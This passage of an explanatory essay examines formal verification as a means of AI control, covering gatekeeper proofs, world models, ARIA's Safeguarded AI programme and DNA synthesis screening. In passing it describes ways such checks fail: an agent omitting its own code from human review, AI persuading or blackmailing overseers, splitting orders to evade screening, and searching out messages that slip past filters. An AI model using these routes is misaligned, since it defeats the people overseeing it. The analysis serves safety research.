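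Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, objects to letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to sitting an exam that you wrote yourself, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*. In AlphaProof Code, experts reviewed every specification, but the agents chose which 1% of the codebase people should look at again. A dishonest agent would leave its own work off that list. Lean checks all the proofs, so the omission would matter little there, but it would matter a great deal for the 26,000 trusted lines. People should read all of those lines and use an agent's suggestions only to choose which ones to read twice.

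That is easy for a payment cap, which the owner could state in one sentence and a programmer could translate into a few lines of Lean. The agent would then supply only the program and the proof, so it couldn't word the specification to its own advantage. When the specification runs to thousands of lines, the firm depends on reviewers who understand both the subject and the formal language, and who stay attentive throughout.

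## Can proofs cover complex systems and the physical world?

A payment cap fits in one sentence because it is about numbers inside a program. But some of the harms people fear most from AI, such as an artificially designed virus, involve living bodies and whole societies. A few researchers hope proofs can prevent those harms too.

In *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Tegmark and the computer scientist Omohundro make the boldest version of this claim. They argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, pays a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads it with drones. Under their plan, the design program would release only designs proved safe for humans, and data centres would run only certified AI programs.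 DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety.

They expect that the powerful AI systems in such a world would mostly not be neural networks, which are too messy to prove much about. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI tools would turn them into ordinary code with proofs. This may work for only part of what a network has learned. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises her mother the way she does.

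Tegmark and Omohundro say that anyone who wants an AI that never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably obey those rules. For a particular computer, "never escapes" can be formalized fairly clearly, for example as "sends no data outside this network". But formalizing "never lies" would require a way to read the AI's beliefs, and formalizing "never invents bioweapons" would require a formula that separates weapons from medicines.

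Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof is enough. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation those axioms allow. They conclude, since computers have a finite number of states, that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find a way to do so.

If a finite machine is completely described and can't reach a forbidden state, a list of all the states it can reach proves that it can't. But the proof may be too long for anyone to write down, so the lack of a known proof doesn't mean there is a flaw. A true claim about a real system can also be unprovable because the axioms leave something out. Suppose the description of a firm's payment system leaves out bank fees. Then nobody can prove that the firm loses at most 100 euros a day, because the axioms allow a bank that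 charges fees, although the firm's actual bank may charge nothing.

Omohundro later put the claim more cautiously in an online discussion. He denied that formal methods can find and guarantee any safety property one might want. He argued that if a system guarantees a property, a proof of that exists, and writing the proof down has many benefits if it is practical. This narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't show that anybody can build machines with the guarantees that the virus example requires.

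### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change the world. A safety specification defines which of those changes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

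The framework grades each part by how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Part | Near the bottom | Part of the way up | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: a rule in ordinary language, which an AI interprets | 3: handwritten formal rules for limited properties | 7: a complete formal statement of everything people might want |
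| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 8: a search that can say how much it has not yet covered | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only a verifier at level 8 or above gives the strong guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want. The payment cap's verifier is at level 10, since the proof fits on a page. The cap's world model is close to level 5, because the theorem about the gate's total holds whatever happens outside the gate, as long as the computer works. Its specification is at level 3. So a tool can score well even though its guarantee covers very little.

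For a more ambitious guarantee, the world model has to include its own uncertainty. In a simple example from the paper, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. If the AI provably obeys the specification according to the model, then the probability that it really obeys for all *n* steps is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Keeping it at 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. Somebody must estimate ε from experience, which is unreliable if the agent looks for situations where the model is wrong.

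*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that relying on a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world, and argues that researchers should study the threats directly instead. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points seem right, since an assumption is easier to criticise once it is written down but may still be false.

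They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI can do harm with one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. The AI also may not need to predict all the consequences of its plan, just as an arsonist doesn't need to predict where the fire will spread.

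### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to build this framework among those with detailed published plans. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

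The programme has since changed course. ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to train special ones to use the programme's tools. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to the tools themselves. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Dalrymple has become the programme's technical adviser, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

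The first applications will be in cybersecurity. Neither reason for the change is that world models failed, so the change isn't evidence that they did. Still, the programme is starting with software, which is already a formal object, and leaving power grids, medical devices and epidemics for later. For scientific models, Ammann suggests the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A consistent model of an epidemic has no internal contradictions, but it may still be wrong about the disease.

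In May 2026 the tools were fully funded, and ARIA still had money to allocate for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after that.

### Rice's theorem

Some people think mathematics itself rules out the whole project. In the early 1950s Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program's behaviour has a given property. (The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do.)

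No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever break a payment cap of 100 euros. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P with its payments switched off and then, if P finishes, pays 200 euros. The new program breaks the cap exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every program.

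Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never does anything unsafe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge University, points out that many popular summaries took this to mean that any complex AI must have unintended consequences. If that were true, it would have huge implications for formal verification too.

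But Rice's theorem only rules out a checker that works for all programs. The firm needs a proof about one gate, and its programmers can write the gate so that the proof is easy. They can leave out complicated loops, for instance, and make the gate handle each request in a fixed number of steps. A gate that has to examine an agent's scripts can avoid the problem by requiring a proof with each script, as in proof-carrying code.

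### When the states multiply

Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a model checker could in principle visit them all, but there are usually far too many. A factory with 40 valves, each with 4 positions, has 4⁴⁰ combinations of valve positions, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A checker that visited a billion of them a second would need about 38 million years, and each additional valve would multiply that time by four.

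Engineers can avoid this by proving properties of each part separately. Suppose a firm has 40 agents and wants them to spend at most 1,000 euros a day in total. It can give each agent its own gate with a daily cap of 25 euros. Each proof covers one gate, and the total limit follows because 40 × 25 = 1,000. Nobody has to consider how the 40 totals might combine. The drawback is that an agent can't pay a 30-euro bill, even if the other 39 have spent nothing.

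*Provably safe systems* makes a similar point about searching for proofs. If a proof is a string of 80 zeros and ones, there are 2⁸⁰ candidates, the same as the number of states in the factory. Splitting the task into two proofs of 40 symbols each reduces this to 2 × 2⁴⁰, or about 2.2 trillion. Finding a good place to split a proof can be difficult, but Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to help because good programmers already divide their work into parts they can reason about separately.

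Systems that involve quantities such as temperature have infinitely many states, so the states can't all be listed. Ammann places some hope in certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. One kind is a function that assigns a number to every state. The number is at or below zero at the start and above zero in every unsafe state, and no step can take it from zero or below to above zero. For the payment cap, the function could be *paid* − 100. This is the method of invariants applied to systems with infinitely many states.

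### Two correct gates and an unsafe tank

Proving the parts separately can go badly wrong if nobody checks how they fit together. Suppose an agent runs a chemical tank with a heater and a vent, and the tank may burst if it gets hot while the vent is closed. Two gates limit the agent:

- The heater gate switches the heater on only if the vent is open.
- The vent gate closes the vent only if the tank is below 50 degrees.

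Even if programmers prove that each gate follows its rule, the agent can still leave the heater running on a sealed tank. It can open the vent, switch the heater on at 20 degrees, and close the vent when the tank reaches 40. The heater gate lets the heater switch on because the vent is open, and the vent gate lets the vent close because 40 is less than 50.

Neither proof contains a mistake. The heater gate's designers assumed that the vent would stay open, and the vent gate's designers assumed that a cool tank would stay cool. The repair is to make the vent gate also check that the heater is off. The two gates together then preserve this invariant, provided they handle one request at a time:

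the vent is open, or the heater is off and the tank is below 50 degrees.

The heater can start only when the vent is open. The vent can close only when the heater is off and the tank is below 50 degrees. After that, the tank stays below 50 because nothing is heating it.

That last step is about the tank, not about either program. If the chemicals react and produce heat, the tank can pass 50 degrees with the heater off. The proof would still be logically valid, but its assumption about the tank would be false.

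Dalrymple and colleagues want to build proofs about large systems out of proofs about their parts, with explicit conditions where the parts meet. They acknowledge that some AI components have no formal specification. For example, nobody can write a formula for correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. It is easier to state a rule for the whole car, such as the distance it must keep from other objects. They also suggest monitoring a system for signs that its world model is wrong, and switching to a trusted backup if any appear. In the tank, a thermometer reading that rose while the heater was off could trigger a mechanical relief valve.

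### What a Mars landing shows

The tank illustrates a common objection to proofs about the physical world. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from a description written in symbols, but not that the description is true.

In 2021 the Perseverance rover landed on Mars with software that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had checked with a formal verification tool called PropCheck. The tool could rule out failures caused by certain software bugs, but it could not guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and by one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If each failure had a single cause, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

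This is a good reason not to call a machine safe just because its software has been proved correct. But a lander is an unusually hard case, because once it is falling towards Mars it has to land. A gate can refuse a request, which is often safe, and then the proof has to cover only the requests the gate allows.

Critics also argue that scientists' models are too incomplete to support proofs about the harms that matter most. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Predicting with certainty what a new virus would do to a person might require simulating all of these cells for years.

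Even a perfect model needs data on the initial state of the system. In 2024 scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model needs such data. They note that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. They would estimate those facts from data and allow generously for error, which is sensible, but the result then depends on the quality of the estimate.

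More capable AI will not necessarily solve this. A better prover can find proofs faster, but the problem here is that we don't know enough about bodies. AI may also speed up biology, though experiments on living things take time.

It would be a mistake to conclude that nobody can prove anything useful about physical objects. Take a weight of mass *m* on an ideal spring of stiffness *k*, at distance *x* from its resting point and moving at speed *v*. Its energy

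E = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

never changes. Since the first term can't be negative, *x* can never be more than √(2E/*k*) in either direction. If E is at most 2 joules and *k* is 100 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point forever. Nobody has to simulate the motion or know exactly where it started. Friction would only reduce the energy, so the limit would still hold, but somebody pushing the weight could break it.

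Engineers use similar reasoning to choose safe limits for many machines. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. So models of physical things can be very reliable without describing every atom. However, the rules for bridges are meant for engineers who want the bridge to stand. An engineer or a hostile AI that wanted it to fall could probably find a design that followed every rule and still had a fatal weakness.

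### DNA machines

A DNA synthesis machine makes DNA from a sequence of letters that its user supplies. Nobody can currently prove that such a machine will never make a sequence that could harm people, because that would require predicting what every possible sequence could do. A sequence might be harmful as part of a virus, or only if someone inserted it into human cells, so the prediction would also have to cover everything people might do with the sequence.

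It is much easier to prove that the machine refuses everything on a fixed list. The specification is that no sequence the machine makes contains an item on the list. This is a safety property, and a short program can enforce it by comparing each stretch of the order with the list. The programmers would need to know some biology, but they wouldn't have to predict an illness.

For instance, suppose the list contained the harmless sequence GATTACA. DNA normally has two strands that run in opposite directions, with A pairing with T and C with G, so the partner of GATTACA is TGTAATC. An order for TGTAATC would produce the same double-stranded molecule, but a gate that checked only for GATTACA would miss it. The proof would still succeed unless the specification covered both strands.

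The machine would also need tamper protection, like that proposed for AI chips, so that its owner could not replace the control computer.

Defenders of the approach are partly right to complain that critics attack the impossible task of predicting harm, although researchers had proposed the fixed list of pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues do list DNA machines that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easier early goals. But the same paper also describes an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. *Provably safe systems* also calls for design programs that release only what is provably safe for humans. The critics are therefore answering a real proposal, and they go too far only if they conclude that no useful proof about a DNA machine is possible.

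The fixed list also has serious gaps. It can't include a pathogen that nobody has seen before, which is the main worry if AI learns to design new ones. It may also miss a variant of a listed sequence that is just as dangerous. Widening the list to include everything similar would catch more variants, but it would also block more legitimate research. Each machine can check only its own orders, so a customer could split an order among several suppliers and end up with something none of the machines would have made, even though each one met its specification, much as the two correct gates produced an unsafe tank. Suppliers would have to share records to detect this.

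Alternatively, the machine could make only sequences that a safety committee had approved and digitally signed. The proof would be just as simple, since the program only has to check a signature. This seems the better design for dangerous work, although waiting for approval would slow down ordinary laboratories. The committee would still have to make the difficult judgement about harm, and an agent might try to persuade its members to sign.

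### Persuasion and other permitted actions

Tegmark and Omohundro warn that AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. They would have secure hardware check precise conditions before a launch instead of leaving the decision to a small group. They suggest that a formal voting procedure could govern changes to these conditions, which people will sometimes need to make. But an AI that can manipulate officers may be able to manipulate voters too.

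The paper also gives computer logins as an easy case, because one can specify that nobody gets in without valid credentials. But an agent that talks an employee into revealing a password can log in without violating that specification. The paper itself mentions that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000, so even a lock proved to open only for the right code would have opened for anyone who tried eight zeros.

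Dalrymple and colleagues explain why it is hard to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who receives it and what that person does next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden phrases, may work for ordinary conversations but fail once an AI searches for messages that get past it.

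One proposal for handling human behaviour is to allow for a set of possible reactions and require safety under every one of them. This can work for a self-driving car. If a pedestrian can move at no more than 3 metres per second, she will be within 6 metres of her present position 2 seconds from now, whatever she decides to do. But there is no such limit on how a person might respond to a message. If the model allows every response, no message is provably safe, because someone might react terribly even to a weather forecast. Leaving some responses out makes the guarantee depend on a guess about people.

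The same problem can arise in purely digital systems. Suppose the bill-paying agent sends an ordinary request to another firm's database, and an unknown bug makes the database delete its records. To prove the request harmless, the gate would have needed an exact model of the other firm's software, including the bug. So a proof can miss harm to another computer, as it can miss harm to a human body, because its model leaves out the thing that is harmed.

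A gate can still limit persuasion by narrowing what the agent may send. The firm could let its agent contact the owner only through a form that reads "Pay supplier 12 the sum of 80 euros?", with the supplier's name taken from the firm's register. The agent could choose which invoices to submit and when, but it could not invent an emergency or flatter her. The owner could no longer ask why a bill was unusually high. She might accept that for routine payments, but a firm that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers has to let it write its own messages.
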